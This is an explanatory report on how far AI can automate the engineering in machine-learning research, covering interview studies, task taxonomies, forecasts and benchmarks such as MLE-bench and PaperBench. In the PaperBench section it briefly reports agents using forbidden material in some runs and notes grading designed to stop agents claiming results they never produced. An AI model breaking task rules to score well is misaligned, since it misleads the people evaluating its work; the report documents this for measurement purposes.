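# Automating the Engineering in Machine-Learning Research: Forecasts, Benchmarks and Evidence

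## What engineering work does machine-learning research involve?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers look for better methods, such as a different network structure, a cleaner set of training examples or a cheaper way to train. Most of this work is experimental. A researcher changes something, trains a model, measures how well it does and compares the result with the one from before the change. Getting from an idea to a measurement takes a good deal of engineering. Somebody has to write the code, get it to run on the available machines, find out why it fails and keep it running for hours or weeks.

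AI systems now do part of that engineering. How much they can take over matters because faster research would produce more capable systems, which could then do more of the research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a July 2025 workshop, defines "AI R&D" broadly as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It defines the automation of AI R&D as any use of AI that speeds up progress in that work. This definition covers both a tool that completes a line of code and a system that runs a whole laboratory. Distinguishing between such cases requires a more detailed description of what researchers do.

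### The research loop

One such description comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), published in August 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Four had helped to develop large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. The other four studied smaller-scale questions, such as new algorithms or the inner workings of trained models. With only eight participants, all invited by the interviewer, the interviews can show what kinds of work exist but not how common each kind is across the field.

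The eight researchers' accounts fit a loop of four stages: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments and analysing results, which informs the next hypothesis. Researchers move back and forth between stages as problems come up. Besides these stages, six of the eight stressed communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work, usually at the start and partly to check that an idea is new.

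One decision from a real project illustrates the loop. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team had to decide how much of the training text should be computer code. Aryabumi and colleagues had argued in 2024 that code also improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language, and had recommended a share of 25%. The team took this as a hypothesis and planned to test it with short trial runs, called ablations, in which they would train on different mixtures, hold everything else constant and compare the scores. To build the experiment, they assembled the code collections, wrote the proportions into a configuration file and set up the tests.

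The trial with 25% code did noticeably worse on English-language tests. The team cut the share to 10% and found no gain on those tests over a mixture with no code. They kept 10% anyway because they wanted a model that could write programs.

### Five kinds of engineering

Owen divides the engineering in this loop more finely. Designing experiments includes prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging, while running them includes organising distributed training and monitoring training runs.

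Prototype engineering is writing the first working version of an experiment. One participant described seeing something odd in a big model, then using a notebook (an interactive document for running short pieces of code) to create the simplest example that would still show it. Another starts from a very simple baseline and gradually adds complexity. Prototype engineering also includes creating new datasets.

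Performance engineering aims to improve a measurable property of a working system, such as speed or memory use, or to make the system run at a larger scale. One participant described the routine as writing a version, making sure it is correct, timing it, finding the slow part and reworking the algorithm. Another had reverse-engineered the design of specialised chips to write code that ran faster on them. Performance work mostly modifies a mature codebase, whereas a prototype tends to add substantial new code to a project.

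Debugging means reproducing an unwanted behaviour, finding its cause and fixing it. One researcher gave the example of a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, that would not load properly from an outside library. The researcher's approach was to try it on a single machine without parallel computation, compare the result with the expected one, and then reintroduce the complications one at a time. In practice, debugging is hard to separate from prototyping. One participant expected a fairly complex training method to need about five rounds of debugging.

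Organising distributed training becomes a separate job once a model needs many chips at once. Someone must divide up the computing time, write the scripts that submit jobs, and deal with faulty networks and hardware. One participant kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments with a timetable for each. At Hugging Face, the team stored 24 terabytes of training data on every machine in the cluster. When a machine failed, copying the data to its replacement took an hour and a half, so the team kept one spare machine with the data already loaded.

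Monitoring runs in progress involves reading logs, spotting failing machines, and restarting anything that has stopped. The SmolLM3 team tracked chip temperatures and memory use, set up automatic alerts, and treated any lasting change in throughput (the amount of text the system processes per second) as a warning.

Only two of the eight participants described these last two jobs to Owen as distinct kinds of work, and those who ran small experiments barely mentioned them. A list of research tasks therefore depends on whose research it describes, and a university group's list would differ from that of a company with tens of thousands of chips.

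How researchers divide their time between engineering and planning is less certain, because nobody timed the participants. Six of the eight called planning and choosing hypotheses extremely important but described spending little dedicated time on it. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, though the more senior ones did less of it themselves. Owen suggests using screen recordings to measure how long each activity takes.

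Figures are available for machine time, at least. Hugging Face spent 276,480 GPU-hours on the main training run for its SmolLM3 model (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train such models). The team also ran more than a hundred ablations, which together with debugging took another 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the total.

### How a bug starts a smaller loop

The workflow is recursive because a single step can require the whole research loop. For example, a researcher who gets an unexpected result while writing the code for a new network architecture must guess at a cause, think of a test that would confirm or exclude it, run the test and interpret the outcome.

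SmolLM3's training went through several of these inner loops. Throughput collapsed within hours of the launch. This had not happened in the ablations, so the team listed what had changed since then: the size of the dataset, the planned number of training steps and possibly the condition of the hardware. They first suspected the hardware. Slow disk reads coincided with the big drop, and moving the data to faster local storage fixed part of the problem, but sharp dips remained. The team then found the same dips on every machine they tested individually, which ruled out a hardware fault. When they shortened the planned run from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the dips shrank. This suggested that the cause was the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The team switched to an older dataloader, and the dips disappeared.

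The same project also had a silent error, which produces wrong results without any error message and so is harder to notice than a fault that slows a run down. For two days after the relaunch, everything looked healthy. But when the team tested intermediate versions of the model, at around a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the 3-billion-parameter model was improving too slowly and doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point.

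The team had already checked the changes to the network and the data, so they looked for other differences between the two projects. The older model had fitted on one GPU, but the new one needed tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations across several GPUs. To test whether this was the cause, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with the new set-up, once split across GPUs and once not. The split version came out worse. In the code, they found that every GPU in a group drew its random starting values from the same seed, so parts of the network that should have started out independent were correlated. They fixed this in a few lines, repeated the comparison to confirm that the gap had closed, and restarted the new model's training from the beginning.

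Hugging Face diagnosed the fault within a day of noticing the gap, and credits the speed to its earlier ablations, which had left few other possible causes. The ablations at full model size had also used tensor parallelism and so had the same fault, but their results had seemed reasonable.

Cases like this blur the line between engineering and research. The fix was trivial to write, and the work was in noticing that a run that looked healthy had a problem and choosing a comparison that would isolate the cause. An odd result may also turn out to be a discovery about the original question rather than a bug.

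### Two senses of "designing experiments"

Owen uses "designing experiments" to mean turning an existing plan into working code, so the category includes prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging. Most scientists use the phrase to mean choosing what to vary, what to compare it with and what outcome would count against the hypothesis.

Choosing the test, also called detailed planning, is part of the stage of creating hypotheses. One participant described it as setting up an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result can distinguish between rival hypotheses. High-level planning is the choice of a research direction. In academic groups, a senior adviser often does the high-level planning by supplying the project idea, and a junior researcher works out the experiments.

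In the SmolLM3 example, deciding to compare mixtures with more and less code while holding the rest constant was detailed planning. Assembling the data and getting the trial to run was "designing" in Owen's sense. The participants expected automation to reach implementation before the choice of ideas, so someone who read "designing experiments" in its everyday sense would think they predicted nearly the opposite.

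In the same vocabulary, an experiment is well-defined when the change to be tested, the data and the measure of success are all given in advance, so that only building and running it remain.

### Agents, benchmarks and degrees of automation

The systems that might take over this work are mostly AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, and it affects the results. Owen recounts that on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, agents did better than models prompted for a single answer.

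A benchmark, such as SWE-bench, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For the interviews, Owen took two tasks from benchmarks then in development and asked participants what it would mean for their work if an AI agent could do them. In the first, the agent receives a model's code and trained parameters and replaces the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, with a sparse version that computes only some of those relations. It then trains the model a little further and measures its performance. In the second, the agent must fix a CUDA stream concurrency error, in which operations that a GPU runs in parallel queues interfere with each other because the program does not enforce the right order. Both were simplified versions of real research tasks, and AI systems in 2024 could do neither.

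Owen also borrows a distinction from labour economics between full automation, where technology does a task alone and replaces the labour in it, and partial automation, where a person still does the task but faster or better with the technology's help. Economists add deskilling, where a task comes to require less skill. These terms apply to tasks rather than whole jobs, so a researcher might hand over debugging entirely, get some help with prototypes and plan exactly as before. Fully automating one task also doesn't determine the effect on the research as a whole. There are three separate questions: what an agent can do in a test, what agents do in real research, and how much faster the research then goes.

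### Epoch AI's task list of 2026

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a much more detailed description of the work than the outline from the eight interviews. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each, and economists rely on it heavily to estimate how automation will affect jobs. It is too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

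Denain, Kwon and Ho instead listed over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, drawing on published literature and their own brainstorming. Where they thought parts of a task might be automated at very different times, they split it. The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses as follows when it applies them to the company's own use of agents:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
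- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

In the 2024 scheme, "Design" covered writing the code. The 2026 scheme puts that work under "Build" and uses "Design" in a sense much closer to its everyday meaning. "Run" is also broader. Besides monitoring and the upkeep of large clusters, it includes keeping a released model available to the public, which did not feature in the interviews.

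For each task the three researchers rated how far current AI automates it, on this scale:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
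| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Ratings 2 to 4 are degrees of partial automation, and only 5 is full automation. The scale measures who does a task, not who decided it was worth doing. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, rates its developers' own workflow on a similar five-level scale but reserves the top level for systems that also choose the research objectives. A "5" on the first scale is therefore a weaker claim than an "L5" in *ZGCM-1*.

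The ratings are the three researchers' own judgement, and they call the exercise "quite subjective". Epoch AI notes that posts in the series represent their authors' views and not necessarily its own. A more basic limitation, which Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge, is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems may not need to write each other memos on key results, and they may make progress in ways that are not part of any human workflow.

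Companies have only partly adopted the scheme. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reports what share of tasks is at each level of automation but not which tasks, and OpenAI uses the categories without the levels. An overall share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every step, so *Handoff* recommends that companies publish the level for each category of task.

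## Why did researchers expect engineering to be automated first, and how firm was the forecast?

Owen also asked the eight researchers which parts of their work AI would take over in the next five years. All eight expected automation to centre on engineering rather than on choosing ideas or interpreting results. They disagreed widely about how much of the engineering AI would do without help by August 2029, when the five years end, and only two expected it to do many tasks alone.

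### How Owen ran the interviews

The UK government's AI Safety Institute funded the study. Owen invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, or had similar experience, and who had worked on new architectures and algorithms, on improving already-trained models, or on building large ones. Owen found some through a search of recent papers and others through professional contacts or referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large company laboratories. Two belonged to open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a doctorate.

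The forecast took up 10 to 20 minutes of each one-hour interview, and most of the rest was spent on daily work and the two test tasks. Owen asked whether any tasks in the participant's own work were especially suited or unsuited to AI automation over the next five years, why, and what the effects would be. Owen then used thematic analysis, which involves labelling each participant's answers by recurring ideas and reviewing the material again as the labels change. A statement such as "six participants mostly expected AI to provide assistance" comes from this labelling, not from a multiple-choice question.

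The method suits Owen's purpose of finding out why researchers disagree, but it makes a weak poll. With only eight participants, one person's answer can shift any count by an eighth of the total, and some participants were Owen's acquaintances or people those acquaintances had recommended. Most also stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions and were describing only the scenario they thought most likely. Owen reports these outlooks without probabilities, so nobody will be able to score them in 2029 the way they would a weather forecast.

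### Agreement about order, disagreement about extent

The two most optimistic participants expected that by 2029 a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an agent would write the code and run it. One of them imagined a large model that managed the code base, ran the experiments and perhaps oversaw the next big training run. Based on how the two described their working time, such agents could do at least half of their current work.

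Four others expected better assistance, such as an improved Copilot (a tool that suggests code while a programmer types) or a program that checks code for common mistakes. They thought AI would do few tasks from start to finish. The last two expected AI to be useful for easier software work but to have only a modest effect on research.

Six of the eight people did not expect AI to fully automate any significant task, so citing the study as a prediction that agents will do research engineering by 2029 means relying on the views of only two.

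One of the two pessimists said the improvement from a copilot, which works alongside a person, could be 20 to 50% at most, and "that's pretty optimistic". The same participant thought that AI able to replace the person's labour might speed up research suddenly and substantially, and doubted only that this would happen soon.

Owen's shorter account of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), presents the disagreement as mainly one of timing. It says all eight participants thought automated engineering would be enough to speed up research substantially, but differed on how good it would have to be. That is hard to reconcile with the view of one participant, who doubted that research would gain much from handing over implementation at all, because writing the code yourself and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is how you come to understand the problem.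 A second participant raised the same concern. Better agents would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how research works. If these two participants are right, researchers would still have to study the code closely before they could interpret a result or think of the next hypothesis, even if agents became fully capable of the engineering.

### Which tasks looked easier

Owen sorted the research tasks into three groups by how easily AI might automate them:

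| Task | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed on how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants seemed likely to keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Easier | Even fixes for simple or familiar errors help, and they are easier to check |
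| Organising distributed training | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

The interview script did not ask participants to rate each task, so Owen inferred the ratings from what they said. Owen rated three of the five engineering tasks as easier to automate and two as unclear. Detailed planning, which is not an engineering task, has the same rating as performance engineering. Senior researchers already delegate detailed planning to students, so they might also be able to delegate it to an AI system. The division between tasks AI would do early and those it would do late therefore does not match the division between engineering and the rest of research.

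Such ratings also call for caution in general. Reviewing earlier attempts to predict automation, Owen notes that rating tasks by their features or matching them to patents explains perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in past waves of automation. Those studies covered whole economies and used fixed scoring schemes, while Owen's ratings at least come from people who do the work.

### How good were the reasons?

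Participants gave several reasons for putting engineering first, and some of them are better than others.

All eight participants described engineering as time-consuming. This is a good reason to expect automating it to matter, but a task can take many hours and still be very hard to automate. The time spent on engineering supports the forecast only if developers work on automating what would save the most time. One participant made roughly this argument, pointing out that coding took up much of people's time and that people were already making significant progress on automating it. Nobody had measured the hours, though, so even the claim that engineering is time-consuming rests on recollection.

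A better reason is that engineering is easier to check. When an agent claims to have fixed a crash, the researcher can test the claim by running the program again, but a bad choice of research direction may take months to become apparent. Easy checking also helps with training. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Developers can therefore train a model cheaply on tasks that have a quick, automatic check.

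But this covers only part of engineering. One participant described getting mathematically wrong results from code that reported no errors, and called this kind of bug "very hard to debug". The SmolLM3 team had the same trouble with its random seeds, and noticed the fault only after two days of apparently healthy training. CSET raises the more general worry that the tasks AI automates first may be unusually easy to describe and assess, in which case rapid progress would stall when AI reached tasks that are harder to describe and assess.

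Debugging also has the advantage that programmers have already written about many errors, and models learn from that text. But the text often lacks the errors and methods specific to new research. One participant spent much of the working day on problems in large computing clusters that no research paper would mention. The participant who had reverse-engineered chips gave that work as a similar example. Their experience helps explain the "unclear" ratings for distributed training and performance engineering. A third participant pointed out that a "well-defined" experiment could mean one with relevant examples in the training data, or one for which the agent receives the same documentation as a human colleague. An agent that needed the examples would be less useful, since examples of new research are unlikely to exist.

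Finally, coding tools were already improving. Programmers widely used AI assistants in 2024, the tools seemed to raise productivity somewhat, and agents had begun to resolve real problems in software projects. Expecting further improvement was an extrapolation, and two participants questioned it. One reported that AI-generated code introduced errors that took time to debug, and that AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would. The other thought that predicting the next token was "a far cry" from what research or top-level software engineering requires.

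Since then, the extrapolation has proved more accurate than the doubts. Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress in coding, even when asked much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, and the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The set was small (a comment under the institute's post puts it at five problems solved out of fifteen). The result is evidence about coding and only indirectly about research engineering, because programming puzzles are very different from an experiment that runs for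 weeks.

These reasons support a narrower forecast than "engineering first". They give good grounds to expect early automation of coding that is familiar and quick to check, but much weaker grounds to expect it for performance work on new hardware or for fixing bugs that raise no error.

### Five obstacles

Participants named five weaknesses of AI that stood in the way. Owen recorded how many people raised each one and how many of those expected it to improve substantially within five years:

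| Obstacle | Raised by | Expected big improvement | A participant's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a method from a paper failed, and nobody knows whether the method or the agent's code was at fault |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | An agent must raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means it can find |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | A model can take in a whole code repository but makes poor use of it |
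| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Finding an abstraction for GPU code that suits both the researcher and the hardware |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Inventing training methods, or making things work at a scale nobody has tried |

Participants expected creating hypotheses and analysing results to be automated later because those stages depend most on open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty. Reliability, however, directly affects engineering. All four people who raised it argued that somebody has to check an unreliable system's work, and that checking may take as much time as the system saved. This applies both to an assistant that completes a few lines and to an agent that works alone.

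The counts are of participants who brought up a subject in conversation, so a 2 beside "novelty" doesn't mean that the other six thought novelty was no problem. Participants were also describing the AI of the time, and the one who called AI's reasoning "a little bit too shallow" was talking about GPT-4.

Three participants had a different reason for doubt. They thought running the agents might use too much of the computing power laboratories need for experiments. Others mentioned the difficulty of fitting AI into the existing code environment, but expected it to be solvable.

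### What if an agent could do the two test tasks?

Owen asked participants how much time they would save if AI could do tasks like the two test examples. Five of the eight expected AI research to accelerate significantly if AI could do tasks like the sparse-attention example, and six expected this for tasks like the GPU concurrency error.

Participants' estimates of the time saved differ widely, and the two given here are not estimates for the whole field. One participant said that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Much of the difference comes from what the two people worked on. The first had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, so the test closely matched their work. The second thought that the code in the test was not very complex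 and that the hard parts of research lay elsewhere.

Participants were more reluctant to give numbers for debugging. One suggested that it might take 70% of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails to work. Six stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty. Three of the eight thought that help with even fairly easy bugs could be significant, while the sceptics wanted help with bugs that produce wrong results but no error message.

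The researchers were answering a conditional question, not predicting when an agent would be able to do the tasks. In the shorter account, Owen reports that six of the eight doubted AI would reach this level in the near future. Most therefore thought such an agent would make a large difference but probably would not arrive soon.

The two participants with the most pessimistic forecasts also thought that solving both tests might not speed up research much. As Owen points out, they may have expected the same technical progress as everyone else and merely doubted that it would help. An agent that reliably did both tasks well before 2029 would have arrived earlier than most of the eight expected. Those two, however, would be wrong only if research then went substantially faster. (Participants had advice on making the tests harder and more varied, and five would have preferred to measure how much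 AI tools raise researchers' productivity.)

### What other researchers expected

A much larger survey, carried out before Owen's study appeared, found a similar order. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks came from machine-learning research:

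- Download an open language model and train it further so that it improves on a given benchmark. The combined forecast gave this at least a 50% chance by 2028.
- Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents put the 50% point 12 years away.
- Take a one-sentence research question, conduct the study and write a paper good enough for such a conference. The 50% point was 19 years away.

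In all three tasks, the AI system gets no further human input. Respondents expected AI to manage further training with a given measure of success first, then rebuilding somebody else's experiment, and finally the complete study. About 250 people answered for each task, so the survey is much stronger evidence about opinion in the field than eight interviews.

The forecast dates are less reliable than the order in which tasks were expected to be automated. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the combined estimate from 2047 to 2116, a gap the researchers could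 not explain. Since the same two wordings were used for all the tasks, comparisons between tasks should be less affected by wording than any single date.

The sample has its own weaknesses. Invitations offering $50 each reached 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023, and 15% of recipients responded, according to AI Impacts' page on the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting.

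Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports another set of interviews, held in March 2024, in which automation was assumed. The interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the mental labour. The researchers said that coding time usually limits small experiments. For large ones the main constraint is computing power, and teams remove most bugs at small scale beforehand. These answers show where engineering slows research, but they can't confirm which task AI would automate first, or when.

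Forethought's interviewers also asked what would happen if no experiment ever had a bug. One researcher thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster, another said 30%, and two said two to five times faster. They didn't all define "bug" the same way, and a broad definition included setting up an experiment correctly but later finding that the question was misguided, which careful coding wouldn't prevent. Estimates of the overall pace of AI progress under full automation ranged from about 2 to 20 times the current pace. Forethought found the five researchers through existing professional contacts and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

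For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The group included seven people at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually becomes capable of scientific discovery. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. This agrees with what Owen's participants had said a year earlier.

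People had come to expect automation to go further. Most of Owen's participants had talked about better assistants. Field and colleagues' interviewees discussed systems that would run complete research cycles, and all but two were comfortable at least speculating about self-reinforcing AI research. One company researcher argued that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. The same person expected the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, to double every four months. At that rate, five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours by the spring of 2027.

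Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a path of gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some had mixed views. A doctoral student at Stanford expected AI to find much more efficient ways to train models within a year or two, but doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas. Eleven of the 25 researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

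The difference between 2024 and 2025 may reflect how participants were chosen and what they were asked, as well as any change in researchers' views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" or at workshops on AI agents for science. People who work on automating research are likely to take the prospect seriously. Owen asked participants about their own tasks over five years, while the later study asked about AI research in general with no fixed date. One researcher, working alone, devised the labels for the interviews, and an AI system helped classify some of the answers.

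CSET's workshop in July 2025 arrived at an order similar to Owen's, with software and hardware engineering on the lowest rung of a "ladder" of apparent difficulty, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. CSET also puts performance optimisation and running computing clusters on the lowest rung, whereas Owen had found both unclear. CSET cites Owen's study but assigns "designing experiments" to scientists rather than engineers, although in that study the phrase covered writing and debugging code. The workshop participants were split between those who expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and those who expected an early plateau.

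The most recent statement goes much further than most of Owen's participants did. In September 2026, with AI already writing most of the code inside the companies that build it, Chan and colleagues wrote that AI systems were on track to automate most AI research and development work "within a few years", and possibly all of it. They expect this to happen before AI automates most other kinds of work, partly because AI research is digital and has many clear measures of success. Respondents to the 2023 survey, by contrast, had tended to place AI research among the harder occupations to automate fully. Chan and colleagues are not a sample of the field, and some of them work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to achieve this automation. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, about a year before Owen's five-year period ends. They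 also note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

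## Which benchmarks test whether AI can build and run an experiment?

The sparse-attention task that Owen showed to the eight researchers is small enough to go through step by step. In a text of 32,768 tokens, full attention compares every token with every token, which makes 32,768 × 32,768 or about 1.07 billion pairs. One common sparse version lets each token look only at a window of 1,024 tokens. That leaves 32,768 × 1,024 pairs, about 34 million, or 32 times fewer. (Both counts ignore the causal mask, the rule that a token may look only at itself and earlier tokens. With the mask, and a window that reaches only backwards, the saving is about 16-fold.)

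Given the model's code and weights (its trained parameters), the agent has to complete these steps:

1. Edit the code. The agent must find where the model computes attention and rewrite it so that the program skips the pairs outside the window. A program that makes all 1.07 billion comparisons and then throws most of them away gives the same answers but saves no time.
2. Load the weights into the changed model. If names or shapes no longer match, the program may stop, or it may carry on with random values in part of the network.
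3. Finetune the model, which means training it a little further so that it adapts to seeing less text at once. The agent has to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and keep the run within the machine's memory.
4. Evaluate the original and the changed model on the same tests. Some of the texts must be much longer than the window, because on short ones sparse and full attention do the same calculation.
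5. Report the effect on quality and speed, and anything that went wrong.

A mistake in the first or fourth step may not produce an error message, so an agent can finish with a report that looks complete but is wrong.

One of Owen's participants wanted to split the task into about 15 steps and grade each, because an agent might manage every step separately and still fail to complete them in sequence. Owen also lists as a weakness of the task that swapping one attention mechanism for another is an easily isolated change, whereas a new way of dividing training among chips would affect much more of the code.

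Public benchmarks differ in how much of this sequence they leave to the agent.

### From short scripts to Kaggle competitions

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 tasks in which an agent can read and write files, run code and inspect the output. The tasks range from raising accuracy on CIFAR-10, an old collection of small images, to BabyLM, a recent research problem about training language models on little text. An agent using Claude 3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5%. Its success rate ranged from 100% on long-established datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges that may have appeared after the model's training, so some of its success may have come from familiarity with well-known data. The tasks are also small. *FML-bench* (2025) notes that most are single-file scripts, unlike typical research code.

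*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with people using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. For each competition, the agent receives the description and the data, trains a model and submits a file of predictions. It has 24 hours and one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent can check on a local server whether its file is valid, but it doesn't see a score. The benchmark's grading code then works out which medal, if any, the file would have won on the competition's own leaderboard. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

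Chan and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the competitions in under two hours, not counting training time, but would need more than ten hours for another 15.

In the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts using AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with the general-purpose scaffold from MLAgentBench. Many of the failures were in running the experiments. Agents overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the run early, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. GPT-4o did about as well without a GPU as with one. When it had two, Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second in the logs they read.

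Agents have improved a lot since then. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported an agent that won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%. On 35 of them, it had a medal within four hours. Counting the best of three runs raises the score, so 72% isn't directly comparable with 16.9%. A fairer comparison is with the 34.1% that o1-preview reached with eight attempts at each competition, which the newer agent more than doubled with only three.

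Smaller differences in medal rates are less reliable. When *MLE-World* (2026) compared several versions of an agent on MLE-bench tasks, a single competition produced 17 of the 31 gold medals. One version won gold in 11.8% of runs and another in 5.9%, but the first submitted valid solutions less often (78.4% against 96.1%) and placed about ten percentile points lower on the leaderboard on average. On most tasks, no version won gold, so progress on those tasks didn't affect the gold rate.

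The human baseline is also limited, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because agents can often use newer techniques than the people who entered the original competition. A Kaggle competition supplies the question, the data and the measure of success, so the experiment is well defined from the start, and there is no large research codebase to understand first. Owen chose other tasks for the interviews partly because Kaggle problems are further from what AI researchers do.

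### Rebuilding a published experiment

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave agents a research paper and asked them to reproduce its results with code written from scratch. They used 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, all of which the conference had singled out for special presentation. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not use the authors' own code. (Agents used forbidden material in 10 of 646 runs, which then scored zero.)

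The agent must produce a code repository with one script that runs everything. Starace and colleagues then run that script on a fresh machine, so that an agent can't earn credit for results it typed in. For each paper, they wrote a rubric with one of its authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. The agent either meets or fails each of the smallest ones, which number 8,316 across the 20 papers. Each concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. A branch's score is the weighted average of its parts. For example, if a branch has two requirements, one with twice the weight of the other, and the agent meets only the heavier one, the branch scores 67%.

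A language model grades the submissions because grading by hand took experts tens of hours per paper. Against expert grades on the same submissions, the best version of this judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and both false passes and missed passes lower the score. That is good enough for comparing agents, but not very precise.

The best agent in the original tests ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited people who held or were studying for machine-learning doctorates to attempt three of the papers, less than a sixth of the benchmark. The best of three attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, which is far from a full replication but above the 26.6% that OpenAI's o1 scored on the same papers.

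A cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades the code without running it. On this version o1 scored 43.4%. Its results on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so an agent can write code that looks right and still not get the experiment to work. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that many attempted only a fraction of the experiments.

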